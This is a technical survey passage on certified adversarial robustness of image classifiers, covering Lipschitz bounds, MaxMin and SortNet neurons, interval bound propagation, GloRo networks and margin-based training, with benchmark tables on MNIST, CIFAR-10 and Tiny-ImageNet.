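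Three one-dimensional tokens, 0, t and −t, are enough to show the effect. Suppose attention weights each token in proportion to the exponential of its product with the first token. All three products are zero, so the weights are equal and the first output is 0. If the first token increases slightly, the weights shift towards t and away from −t, and the first output changes at a rate of (2t² + 1)/3. This rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases. If the tokens stay within a bounded range, the rate is bounded too, but in this example the bound grows with the square of the range.

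Brau and colleagues describe several alternatives to standard dot-product attention. One computes the attention weights from the negative squared distance between tokens. This gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. A smaller change rescales the attention scores during training. LipsFormer, a redesigned transformer, computes the weights from the angle between tokens. It also replaces layer normalization, which divides by the spread of a token's values and so becomes arbitrarily steep as that spread approaches zero. These changes have been more useful for stabilizing training than for certification. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

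## Two limits: piecewise-linear networks and per-pixel perturbations

With orthogonal layers and MaxMin, the layer-wise bound can equal the true global constant. Even then, the certified radius can be smaller than the distance to the decision boundary, because these networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they compute a linear function on each region of the input space. Leino showed that this gap occurs wherever the boundary has a corner, and that using a local constant doesn't remove it. Separately, layers with bounded norms lose much of their expressive power when an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The most successful global method for this setting replaces the linear neuron with a different one.

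### What happens at a corner

The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) is negative where both inputs are negative and positive where at least one is positive. Its decision boundary is two half-lines that meet at a right angle at the origin. A single pair of MaxMin units computes f exactly, with a layer-wise Lipschitz bound of 1 that equals the true constant.

At the point (0.8, 0.8), f equals 0.8, so the certified radius is 0.8. The nearest boundary point is the corner, at a distance of √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13. The certified radius is therefore 29% smaller than the true radius, even though the bound on the Lipschitz constant is exact.

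The loss occurs because points with the same certified radius are not all the same distance from the boundary. On the positive side, the points at distance 1 from the boundary form two straight lines joined by a quarter circle around the corner. The points with a certified radius of 1 are those where f = 1, which form two straight lines that meet at (1, 1). The point (0.8, 0.8) lies between the quarter circle and (1, 1), so it is robust at radius 1 but not certified at that radius. Where at least one input is negative, f equals the signed distance and the certificate is exact.

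The gradient of f is (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) where x₂ is larger, so its length is always 1. The local constant is therefore 1 in every ball, so the local certificate at (0.8, 0.8) is also 0.8.

The example also shows that preserving the gradient's length is not enough for an exact certificate. Brau and colleagues note that if a smooth function has a gradient of length 1 in a region around its boundary, it equals the signed distance near that boundary. The gradient of f has length 1 almost everywhere, but f is not smooth because its gradient jumps from one direction to the other along the diagonal. The certificate falls furthest below the true distance there.

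Leino's general argument uses the same mismatch. For a given radius, a global certificate requires the same margin at every point, so the edge of the certified region is a level set of the margin. In a piecewise-linear network, that level set has only flat pieces, but the edge of the robust region curves around corners in the decision boundary. A piecewise-linear network with such a boundary therefore cannot certify all of its robust points. This is consistent with Leino's theorem that, for any decision boundary, some Lipschitz function certifies it exactly, because that function is the distance to the boundary, and its level sets curve around corners.

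### Why local constants share the limit

Leino proved that local certification is also incomplete for piecewise-linear networks, even if the certifier knows every local constant exactly. The proof considers the points at distance exactly ε from the boundary. If the local constant is the same at all of them, the local certificate works like a global one and the previous argument applies. If the constant varies, it must jump somewhere, because a piecewise-linear network has only finitely many slopes. A certificate requires a margin of ε times the constant, so the required margin also jumps, but the actual margin changes gradually. Near the jump, on the side with the larger constant, the actual margin is too small, so a point at distance ε from the boundary has no certificate at radius ε.

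A more direct argument covers both local and global constants. The certified radius equals the true distance only if the margin falls at the fastest allowed rate along the whole straight line to the nearest boundary point, which requires the gradient to be parallel to that line. Around a corner of the decision boundary, these lines run in infinitely many directions, but a piecewise-linear network has only finitely many gradients, so the certificate can be exact in only finitely many of those directions.

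Other certifiers may have the same limit. Leino's first theorem applies to any method whose certified region has flat sides when the network is piecewise linear, and Leino suggests that Fast-Lin is one such method. Complete verifiers avoid the limit but are much slower.

### Corners in many dimensions

Leino used a thought experiment to estimate how the loss grows with dimension. Suppose that d flat faces meet at right angles, as they do for the maximum of d inputs. On the positive side of the corner there is a cube of side ε in which no point has a certificate at radius ε. Only the part of the cube within distance ε of the corner is really non-robust. As a share of the cube's volume, this part is

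π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 79% in two dimensions, 52% in three and 0.25% in ten. In high dimensions, almost every point in the cube is robust but uncertified. The point farthest from the corner is √d · ε away from the boundary. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is 55 times the radius the certificate fails to prove.

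These figures describe volume near an idealized corner, not real images. Images occupy a tiny part of the input space, and the boundary near a typical image may have few corners or only blunt ones. The loss shrinks as the corner's angle widens and disappears when the boundary is flat.

### Rounding corners with more neurons

A piecewise-linear network can approximate a curve with many short flat pieces. Adding one piece to the example gives

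g(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/√2).

This function has the same boundary and the same constant of 1, but at (0.8, 0.8) it equals 1.13 and certifies the full distance to the boundary. The certificate is now weakest halfway between two adjacent directions of the three, where it covers 92% of the distance. With ten evenly spaced directions, it would cover at least 99.6% everywhere.

High dimensions require many more pieces. Certifying 90% of the distance along a given line to the corner requires a gradient within about 26 degrees of that line. A comparison of areas shows that covering all the lines at a right-angled corner in 100 dimensions takes at least 800,000 different gradients. A deep network can have far more linear pieces than neurons, so the number of neurons need not grow as fast.

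Leino tested how many neurons rounding takes, using synthetic points in two dimensions. The two classes lay on either side of the boundary max(x₁, x₂) = 0, all at least 0.5 away from it, and the positive points curved around the corner at that distance. Two MaxMin neurons can represent the boundary, and every point is robust with respect to it. Leino trained networks with one hidden layer of 2, 20 or 200 neurons, using Leino and colleagues' method, which builds the global certificate into the training loss. The network with 20 neurons certified more points than the two-neuron network that implements the ideal boundary, but only the one with 200 neurons, 100 times the minimum needed to represent the boundary, certified nearly all of them.

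The factor of 100 is hard to generalize to other networks. It comes from one toy dataset and from networks with a single hidden layer. These networks can only add up the outputs of their MaxMin pairs, so they cannot directly take the maximum of many pieces. The training procedure may also have failed to find smaller solutions.

The smaller networks in the experiment learned a blunter corner, which makes certification easier but moves the boundary away from its ideal position. In a real classifier, the limit could therefore lower ordinary accuracy as well as leave robust points uncertified, and comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack would show only part of its effect.

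Leino also expects extra neurons to create a generalization problem. Training rewards a network for rounding the corners of its level sets only near training images. Even if the network has learned a good decision boundary, a test image near another corner may be correctly classified and robust but have no certificate.

### Smooth activations

As a remedy, Leino proposed designing activations that preserve the gradient's length, as MaxMin does, but also allow curved level sets. Randomized smoothing, a probabilistic method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, naturally produces smooth boundaries. Leino suggested that this may partly explain its high certified accuracy.

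Later work has neither confirmed nor refuted the proposal, but researchers have made considerable progress without smooth activations. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* uses a piecewise-linear activation designed to represent one-dimensional functions that MaxMin networks cannot. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues reported the highest certified accuracies to date on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, also using a piecewise-linear activation, based on the absolute value.

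However, Hu and colleagues' network is not piecewise linear as a whole, because it combines each feature's values across the image by taking their Euclidean norm. This norm has curved level sets and is the same function that gives the distance to a corner. Hu and colleagues use it to keep the Lipschitz bound tight, so its benefit is not direct evidence for Leino's explanation.

Kuang and colleagues' sine and cosine pairs are smooth, so they are closer to what Leino proposed. But we can't tell how much smoothness contributed to their networks' low losses, because Kuang and colleagues also changed how the network handles biases and scales.

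### Per-pixel perturbations

The curve in the corner example comes from Euclidean distance. Many robustness tests instead measure a perturbation by the largest change to any pixel value (the maximum norm, or ℓ∞). Under this norm, an attacker must change both values by 0.8 to reach the corner from (0.8, 0.8), and 0.8 is the radius that f certifies. In general, the points at a fixed per-pixel distance from a flat-sided boundary also form a flat-sided surface, so a piecewise-linear function can match this distance exactly.

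The usual per-pixel limits on CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255. A Euclidean certificate of radius r also covers per-pixel changes of up to r/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55, and covering a per-pixel limit of 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74, more than 12 times the conventional 36/255.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that BRONet-L, a strong Euclidean network, certifies 42.5% of test images at a Euclidean radius of 108/255. That radius corresponds to a per-pixel limit just under 2/255. Under a per-pixel attack at 2/255, the network still classified 68.8% of images correctly, but at 8/255 it classified only 21.0% correctly. Much of the loss at 2/255 therefore comes from converting the Euclidean certificate to a per-pixel one, whereas at 8/255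 the network itself is fragile.

### Why the layer-wise bound is loose per pixel

In the maximum norm, a matrix's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. A row attains its sum when the signs of the perturbation match those of its weights, and different rows usually need different signs. Yet the layer-wise bound assumes that all of a layer's outputs can reach their extremes together, in whatever combination is worst for the next layer.

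For example, one layer can map (x₁, x₂) to half the sum and half the difference, and the next can add and subtract these to recover (x₁, x₂). The rows of the first matrix have absolute sums of 1 and those of the second have absolute sums of 2, so the layer-wise bound in the maximum norm is 2, although the two layers together return their input unchanged and have a Lipschitz constant of 1. In Euclidean distance, the spectral norms are 1/√2 and √2, so the bound is exactly 1. The same construction with 1,024 values has a layer-wise bound of 1,024 in the maximum norm and still 1 in Euclidean distance.

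An engineer could try to remove the looseness by requiring every row sum to be at most 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* proves that networks with ordinary activations then cannot robustly represent some very simple classifiers, such as logical OR, which is 1 if any of the input's d coordinates is 1. Suppose the network must distinguish the all-zero input from the d inputs that contain a single 1. The all-zero input is at distance 1 from each of the others, so a nearest-neighbour classifier certifies them all at radius 1/2.

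For OR, the proof takes only a few steps:

1. The absolute weights of a first-layer unit add up to at most 1. Switching on one of the d inputs therefore changes the unit by at most 1/d on average over the d choices.
2. An activation with constant 1 that acts on each unit separately cannot enlarge these changes. Later layers only form weighted sums whose absolute weights also add up to at most 1, so the average change stays at most 1/d for every logit.
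3. The lead of one class over the other then changes by at most 2/d on average. Since the lead must switch sides, the margin at the all-zero input or at one of the other inputs is at most 1/d.
4. In the maximum norm, the certified radius is half the margin, so it is at most 1/(2d).

With 784 inputs, the size of an MNIST image, the radius is below 0.0007 instead of 0.5, whatever the network's width or depth. The paper proves the same limit for every non-constant function of zeros and ones that depends only on the number of ones, for a suitable choice of examples.

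Changing the activation does not help either, as long as it acts on each unit separately. The paper proves that no such network can approximate the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1 with a worst-case error below 1/2 − 1/(2d). A constant output of 1/2 already achieves an error of 1/2. Unlike Anil and colleagues' theorem about ReLU, this result also covers the absolute value, which preserves the gradient's length. For non-negative inputs, the maximum of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference. A network can compute this with a layer-wise bound of 1 in Euclidean distance, but 2 in the maximum norm.

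These theorems apply only when every linear layer must have norm at most 1, and the paper notes that bounding the whole network more carefully might avoid them. They do not show that a global constant is insufficient, since the nearest-neighbour classifier for OR has a global constant of 1 and the best possible radius.

MaxMin avoids the limit in principle because it compares units rather than treating each separately. A change in either input of a pair can pass through the maximum at full strength, so each layer can roughly double the average change. But however wide it is, a MaxMin network needs more than ⌈log₂ d⌉ layers to approximate the maximum of d inputs, which means at least 11 for an MNIST image. Representing every function of d zeros and ones requires depth that grows in proportion to d. Earlier experiments used at most four layers because deeper MaxMin networks were difficult to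 train in this norm. On MNIST with a per-pixel limit of 0.3, such a network classified 97.0% of test images correctly but certified only 2.0%.

### Neurons that measure distance

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance. An ℓ∞-distance neuron computes

max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ|, plus b,

where the wᵢ and b are learned numbers. If no input changes by more than ε, none of the absolute differences changes by more than ε, and neither does their maximum. The neuron therefore has constant 1 in the maximum norm for every choice of weights, and a network of such neurons needs no further constraint.

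The neuron can compute the maximum of its inputs. If every wᵢ is −c, with c large enough to make all the differences positive, the largest difference is the largest input plus c, and setting b = −c cancels the c. Because OR is a maximum, one neuron can represent it for any number of inputs without scaling down its output. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* proves that two layers can represent every function of zeros and ones exactly.

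SortNet, from the same paper, generalizes this design. A SortNet neuron adds a learned number to each input, applies an activation such as the absolute value, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Sorting never increases the largest change, so the neuron also has constant 1. With all the weight on the largest value, it becomes an ℓ∞-distance neuron. Other weights let it use the smaller values.

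Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would make training very slow. The practical version gives position k the weight (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), with ρ between 0 and 1, and estimates the weighted sum without sorting, by dropping each value at random with probability ρ and taking the largest one left. The k-th largest value is the result exactly when it is kept and all k − 1 larger ones are dropped, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). If all values are non-negative, the average result therefore equals the weighted sum. The random dropping may also reduce overfitting, as dropout does in ordinary networks.

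### Interval bound propagation

The main local alternative in this norm is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε for each pixel value and computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time. If the inputs of a linear unit can change by at most r₁, r₂, …, its output can change by at most |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of the input range. The prediction is certified if the resulting lower bound on the predicted class's lead over each other class is positive.

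The method is local because the ranges depend on the input. It is never looser than the layer-wise bound in the maximum norm, and it can be tighter when some ReLUs stay inactive throughout the box. But it discards relations between units. In the example of the two layers that cancel, it doubles the width of each range, just as the layer-wise bound does.

Interval bounds become useful when engineers train the network to keep them narrow, by computing the classification loss from the worst logits the bounds allow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that training with tighter linear bounds has consistently given worse results than training with interval bounds. A common explanation is that the tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimize.

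The strongest recent methods use intervals only as part of the training loss. Melis and colleagues train a teacher network on attacked images. They then train a second network of the same design to reproduce the teacher's predictions even on attacked inputs, and add an interval loss with a small weight. After training, a complete verifier splits ReLUs whose input sign is uncertain into cases until it proves robustness, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

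On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.4% of test images, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The second network withstood the attacks on 68.4% of test images and had a certified accuracy of 65.1%. Lowering the weight of the interval loss raises ordinary accuracy. It also raises certified accuracy until the weight becomes too low, after which the verifier fails on more and more images.

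### How the two approaches compare

SortNet, published in 2022, certified more CIFAR-10 images than every interval-based method in its comparison. At 8/255, it certified 40.4% of images, compared with 35.0% for the best interval-trained network. At 2/255, a method that used mixed-integer programming certified 60.5%, compared with 56.9% for SortNet, but it took about 100,000 seconds to certify the test set, while SortNet took 8. SortNet also trained faster. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the smaller SortNet model took 715 seconds for one pass through the data, compared with 16,269 for an interval-based method that certified slightly fewer images.

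Interval-based training has since overtaken SortNet at small perturbation limits. The table compares SortNet's published results with later ones from Melis and colleagues and, for the reduced ImageNet, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), which also used an adversarially trained teacher. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Dataset | Per-pixel limit | SortNet, certified | SortNet, ordinary accuracy | Interval-based, certified | Interval-based, ordinary accuracy |
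|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.14 | 99.01 | 98.53 | 99.25 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.40 | 98.46 | 93.98 | 98.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 56.94 | 67.72 | 65.08 | 79.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40.39 | 54.84 | 35.84 | 53.69 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 18.18 | 25.69 | 28.19 | 40.06 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 9.54 | 14.79 | 14.12 | 28.62 |

SortNet leads only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, extended this lead by adding 10 million artificial images to the training data, which raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.78%. On CIFAR-100 at the same limit, artificial images raised it from 9.20% to 17.28%. De Palma found that using a teacher did not significantly improve certified accuracy at 8/255 and suggested that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at large perturbations.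 A plausible reason is that a larger box leaves more ReLUs uncertain, so training must flatten the network more to keep it verifiable.

At small perturbation limits, much of SortNet's deficit comes from its low accuracy on unperturbed images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the interval-trained network certifies more images than SortNet classifies correctly. SortNet has only fully connected layers, while its competitors use convolutions, which suit images. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using a global rather than a local bound.

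The contrast in the table is also not strict, because the best SortNet models for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet end in a small ordinary network, which the certifier handles with intervals. On CIFAR-10, the purely global version is nearly as good, at 56.67%. The interval-based results depend on a verifier that can take minutes per image, and De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds. A purely global SortNet certificate needs only the margin from one evaluation of the network.

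Both approaches remain far below what networks without certificates achieve. At a per-pixel limit of 8/255, the best SortNet certifies 41.78% of CIFAR-10 test images. Brau and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that withstands attacks on 74% of them at the same limit, after training on 300 million artificial images.

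## Training a network to keep its global constant small

Orthogonal layers and MaxMin limit a network's global constant, but the certified radius also depends on the margin. A network with constant 1 certifies radius ε only where its margin exceeds √2 · ε. If its margins are tiny, its certificates are valid but cover radii too small to be useful. Training therefore needs to minimize a loss that decreases as the margin grows relative to the constant.

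### What ordinary training does to the constant

Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which converts the logits into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct class. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y · f(x))). Béthune and colleagues illustrate its effect with two inputs, −1 and 1, each labeled with its own value. The function f(x) = Wx classifies both correctly for any positive W, and its loss, log(1 + exp(−W)), falls toward zero as W grows but never reaches it. Training therefore keeps increasing W, which is also the Lipschitz constant of f, although the certified radius stays at W/W = 1.

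Béthune and colleagues proved that an unconstrained network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit as its cross-entropy approaches zero on a training set with at least two different labels. When they trained a convolutional network on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

A large margin thus does not show that an ordinary network is robust. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a 56-layer residual network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin was 10.2 at the image but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

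### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues' method, Lipschitz-margin training, puts the certificate's condition into the loss. Certifying the correct class at radius c requires its logit to exceed every other logit by √2 · c · L, where L is the computed Lipschitz bound. The method adds this amount to every logit except the correct one and then computes the usual loss, so training pushes the correct logit to exceed the others by at least that margin.

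Because L is a differentiable function of the weights, gradient descent can reduce the loss by widening the margin or by lowering L. Scaling up the logits does not help, because the handicap grows with them.

During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues run one step of the power method per weight update, which adds about as much computation as one more image in the batch. Their bound includes batch normalization. Several earlier penalties restricted only the weight matrices, so batch normalization could undo the restriction by rescaling their output.

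The radius c controls the trade-off between fitting the training data and keeping L small. At c = 0 the method is ordinary training. If c is extremely large, the loss is lowest when the network outputs the same logits for every input, which makes L zero.

On MNIST, the method removed most of the looseness that Tsuzuku and colleagues had measured in an unregularized network. The ratio of the computed bound to the estimated global constant fell from 39.9 to 1.42. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation of 0.97 with which an attack had fooled the unregularized network.

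A 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, was much harder to certify. Lipschitz-margin training lowered its accuracy from 98.3% to 96.4%, and the median certified radius was only 0.029. The training did make the network harder to attack, raising its accuracy under perturbations of length 0.5 from 21% to 55%. With c = 0.1 and a small change to the architecture, the median certified radius exceeded 0.08, but accuracy dropped to 86%.

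### The "cannot certify" class

Leino and colleagues built certification into the network's output. Their GloRo networks, short for "globally robust", have one extra class, written ⊥, which means that the network cannot certify its prediction. Let yᵢ be the logit of class i, Kᵢ a Lipschitz bound for that logit, and j the class with the highest logit. The logit of the extra class is

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε].

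If any ordinary class beats ⊥, its prediction is robust at radius ε. The proof has three steps:

1. Only class j can beat ⊥, because y⊥ is at least as large as every other ordinary logit.
2. Suppose yⱼ > y⊥, and move the input by at most ε. The logit of a rival i rises to at most yᵢ + Kᵢε, which by the definition of y⊥ is at most y⊥ − Kⱼε.
3. The logit of class j falls to no less than yⱼ − Kⱼε, which is greater than y⊥ − Kⱼε. Class j therefore still wins.

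The proof assumes that every Kᵢ is a true upper bound. Brau and colleagues note that the published GloRo code did not always meet this condition.

A classifier with one input and three classes shows how the calculation works. Its logits are

f₁(x) = 4 + x, f₂(x) = 2.5 − x, f₃(x) = 2 + 4x.

At x = 0 the logits are 4, 2.5 and 2, so the classifier predicts class 1. The logits' separate Lipschitz constants are 1, 1 and 4. For ε = 0.5, class 2 gives 2.5 + (1 + 1) · 0.5 = 3.5 and class 3 gives 2 + (4 + 1) · 0.5 = 4.5. The logit of ⊥ is the larger of these values, 4.5. It exceeds class 1's logit of 4, so the network does not certify the prediction. Class 3 prevents certification even though it has the lowest logit at x = 0, because its logit has the largest Lipschitz constant.

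The prediction is in fact robust at this radius, since the nearest boundary is at x = 2/3, where classes 1 and 3 tie. The sum K₁ + K₃ = 5 is too large because it allows for f₁ falling while f₃ rises, but the two rise together. Using the constant for the difference between the two logits avoids this error. This constant is 3 for classes 1 and 3, and 2 for classes 1 and 2. Both rivals now contribute 3.5, and the network certifies class 1. The next table adds the rule that uses a single constant for the whole vector of logits. Here that constant is K = √18, so √2 · K = 6.

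| Constant used | Class 2 after adding the allowance | Class 3 after adding the allowance | Certified at ε = 0.5? | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2 times the constant of the whole vector | 5.5 | 5.0 | no | 0.25 |
| Sum of the two separate constants | 3.5 | 4.5 | no | 0.40 |
| Constant of the difference | 3.5 | 3.5 | yes | 0.67 |

### Global robustness

No useful classifier can be locally robust everywhere, but one that may answer ⊥ can be globally robust. Leino and colleagues call a classifier globally robust at ε if any two inputs within distance ε of each other receive the same class, unless at least one receives ⊥. Regions assigned different classes are then more than ε apart, and the classifier answers ⊥ in the strip between them.

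A GloRo network has this property if it computes the extra logit with ε/2. This follows from the same midpoint argument as in the existence theorem.

In use, such a network behaves like an ordinary network with a certifier that withholds uncertified predictions. A network that always outputs ⊥ is also globally robust, so global robustness is useful only if the network is also accurate.

### Two ways to train with the extra class

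The first GloRo loss is cross-entropy over all the classes, including ⊥, which is never the correct label. The loss on an image is high unless the network classifies the image correctly and certifies it.

The second separates these two goals. Leino and colleagues adapted it from TRADES, a method of adversarial training:

loss = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + λ · D(f̄(x) ‖ f(x)).

Here f̄ is the network with the extra class and f is the network without it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalizes any probability shifted from the ordinary classes to ⊥, whether or not the prediction is right, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. TRADES itself uses perturbations found by an attack, which can miss the worst case, whereas GloRo's bound covers every allowed perturbation.

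For ReLU networks, the second loss raised certified accuracy from 49.3% to 51.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.2% to 15.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. Ordinary accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 4 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Lipschitz-margin training raises every wrong logit, even for classes whose boundaries are far away. Both GloRo losses instead leave those logits unchanged and add one logit for the most threatening rival class.

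### The first comparison with local bounds

Leino and colleagues trained GloRo networks with two to seven convolutional layers and compared them with KW and BCP, the two methods that had achieved the best certified accuracies until then. KW, from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, bounds the worst-case logits with a "dual" network derived from the original. BCP trains and certifies with a local Lipschitz bound. The main GloRo networks used MaxMin, while KW and BCP used ReLU, so the table also lists the better GloRo result with ReLU. All figures are certified accuracies in percent.

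| Dataset | Radius | GloRo, MaxMin | GloRo, ReLU | KW | BCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 84.7 |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 62.8 | 51.9 | 44.5 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 58.4 | 51.0 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 22.4 | 15.6 | – | 20.1 |

(KW ran out of memory on Tiny-ImageNet.)

With MaxMin, the global bound did best on every benchmark, by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on MNIST at the larger radius. This result refutes the view that a global constant is too large for useful certificates, but it does not show that the global bound alone produced the gain. With ReLU, GloRo still led on MNIST, tied on CIFAR-10 and trailed BCP by 4.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet, although Leino and colleagues describe the ReLU networks as matching or beating both KW and BCP. Part of GloRo's advantage is that it can more easily use different activations. It needs only the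 activation's Lipschitz constant, whereas engineers would have to rework KW and BCP to use MaxMin.

Leino and colleagues took accuracies for competing methods from the original papers where they could, and did not try every combination of training settings for their own networks, so small differences mean little. They also list 58.7% for BCOP and 59.1% for the Cayley layer on CIFAR-10. Adding the constant to the loss thus worked about as well as building orthogonal layers. Lipschitz-margin training reached only 38.1% on CIFAR-10 and 40.6% on MNIST at a radius of 1.58, so using a global bound in the loss was not enough alone.

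GloRo training lowered ordinary accuracy, but by less than competing methods did. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues report 85.7% for a conventionally trained network, 77.0% for GloRo, 65.7% for BCP and 60.1% for KW. On Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo reached 35.5% and the conventional network 35.9%.

The global bound was also much faster to use. The next table gives the costs on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Seconds per pass through the data | Number of passes | Training memory per image | Time to certify the test set |
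|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 1.8 | 115 | 2.5 MB | – |
| GloRo | 6.9 | 800 | 3.6 MB | 0.4 seconds |
| BCP | 47.5 | 200 | 12.7 MB | 5.8 seconds |
| KW | 516.8 | 60 | 100.9 MB | 42 minutes |

GloRo needed the most passes but took the least time, about an hour and a half, compared with 2.6 hours for BCP and 8.6 hours for KW, which ran on a different graphics card. On Tiny-ImageNet, a pass took 40 seconds with GloRo and 799 seconds with BCP.

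Randomized smoothing certified 64.2% of CIFAR-10 images, more than GloRo, but 59.1% of MNIST images at radius 1.58, fewer than GloRo. Its certificates are only probabilistic, and it took more than ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set.

### How tight the bounds became

The existence theorem shows that some function has local Lipschitz constants all equal to its global one, and that this global constant certifies every point. To see how close training came to such a function, Leino and colleagues compared three bounds for each network on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the predicted class's logit and another. The upper bound is the layer-wise bound used for certification. The global lower bound is the largest ratio of output change to input distance that an optimizer found between any two inputs, starting from 100 pairs of test images. The local lower bound is the largest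 ratio it found inside the ball around a test image, averaged over 100 images.

| Network | Global upper bound | Global lower bound | Mean local lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, conventional | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 |
| MNIST, GloRo | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, conventional | 12,000,000 | 1,100 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10, GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, conventional | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 |
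| Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

Rescaling the logits changes all three numbers but not their ratios, so the ratios matter more. For the conventional CIFAR-10 network, the upper bound is about 11,000 times the global lower bound, which is 11 times the local one. For the GloRo network, the two factors are 1.4 and 3. Training against the bound therefore made the computed constant nearly exact and the function's steepness more uniform. The lower bounds come from an optimizer that can miss the steepest places, so the true constants may be higher and the global upper bound tighter than it looks. The search is harder with more input dimensions, which may explain part of the larger gap on Tiny-ImageNet.

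Leino and colleagues calculated that replacing the global upper bound of 15.8 with the lower bound of 11.0 would raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. The true constant cannot be below 11.0, so using the exact global constant would certify at most 64% for this network. An attack leaves 69.2% of the images correctly classified, and no sound certifier can exceed that percentage. The loose bound on the global constant therefore accounts for at most about 6 of the 11 points between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The remaining 5 or more could come from using one constant for all inputs, from perturbations that the attack missed, or from margins that shrink more slowly than the constant allows.

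A local bound might therefore certify more of the images that this network already classifies robustly. It could not certify the 31% that the network gets wrong under attack, which require a different network.

On MNIST, the ReLU network had an upper bound of 3.2, a global lower bound of 3.0 and a mean local lower bound of 2.1. Its bound was tighter than the MaxMin network's and its steepness more uniform, yet it certified 11 points fewer. A more plausible explanation for MaxMin's advantage than tightness or uniformity is that MaxMin networks can achieve larger margins for the same bound.

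### Temperature and the accuracy trade-off

Networks with a fixed constant of 1 have small margins by design. Certifying the CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2. At that margin, two-class cross-entropy assigns the correct class a probability of only 55%, so the gradient of the loss is almost as large on images that the network has already certified as on images it gets wrong.

Béthune and colleagues showed that a single parameter, the temperature τ, controls this behaviour. It multiplies the scores before the loss is computed, which has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant of τ. (Others divide by the temperature instead, so their high temperatures correspond to low τ.) For two correctly classified images with scores of 0.1 and 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is 1.8 times as large for the first image as for the second at τ = 1, and about 5,900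 times as large at τ = 10.

When τ is very small, the loss is almost a straight line, and minimizing it maximizes the average certified radius, with the radii of misclassified images counted as negative. The resulting classifier can be very inaccurate, because a few images far from the boundary can outweigh many near it. Béthune and colleagues proved that its error can come arbitrarily close to 50%, even for some pairs of classes that do not overlap. When τ is very large, the loss mainly rewards accuracy. The network then behaves more like an unconstrained one and needs more training data to generalize.

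With well-chosen loss settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 without skip connections, batch normalization or dropout. Béthune and colleagues therefore attribute much of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the default τ = 1 and not to the constraint. However, when they varied the settings of three losses, higher ordinary accuracy came with lower robust accuracy.

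Later work combined the temperature with the handicap from Lipschitz-margin training. Brau and colleagues describe a cross-entropy loss that subtracts an offset m from the correct logit and divides all the logits by the temperature t. For a 1-Lipschitz network, a typical offset is √2 · ε. Larger values of t improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy.

### Many classes and limited margins

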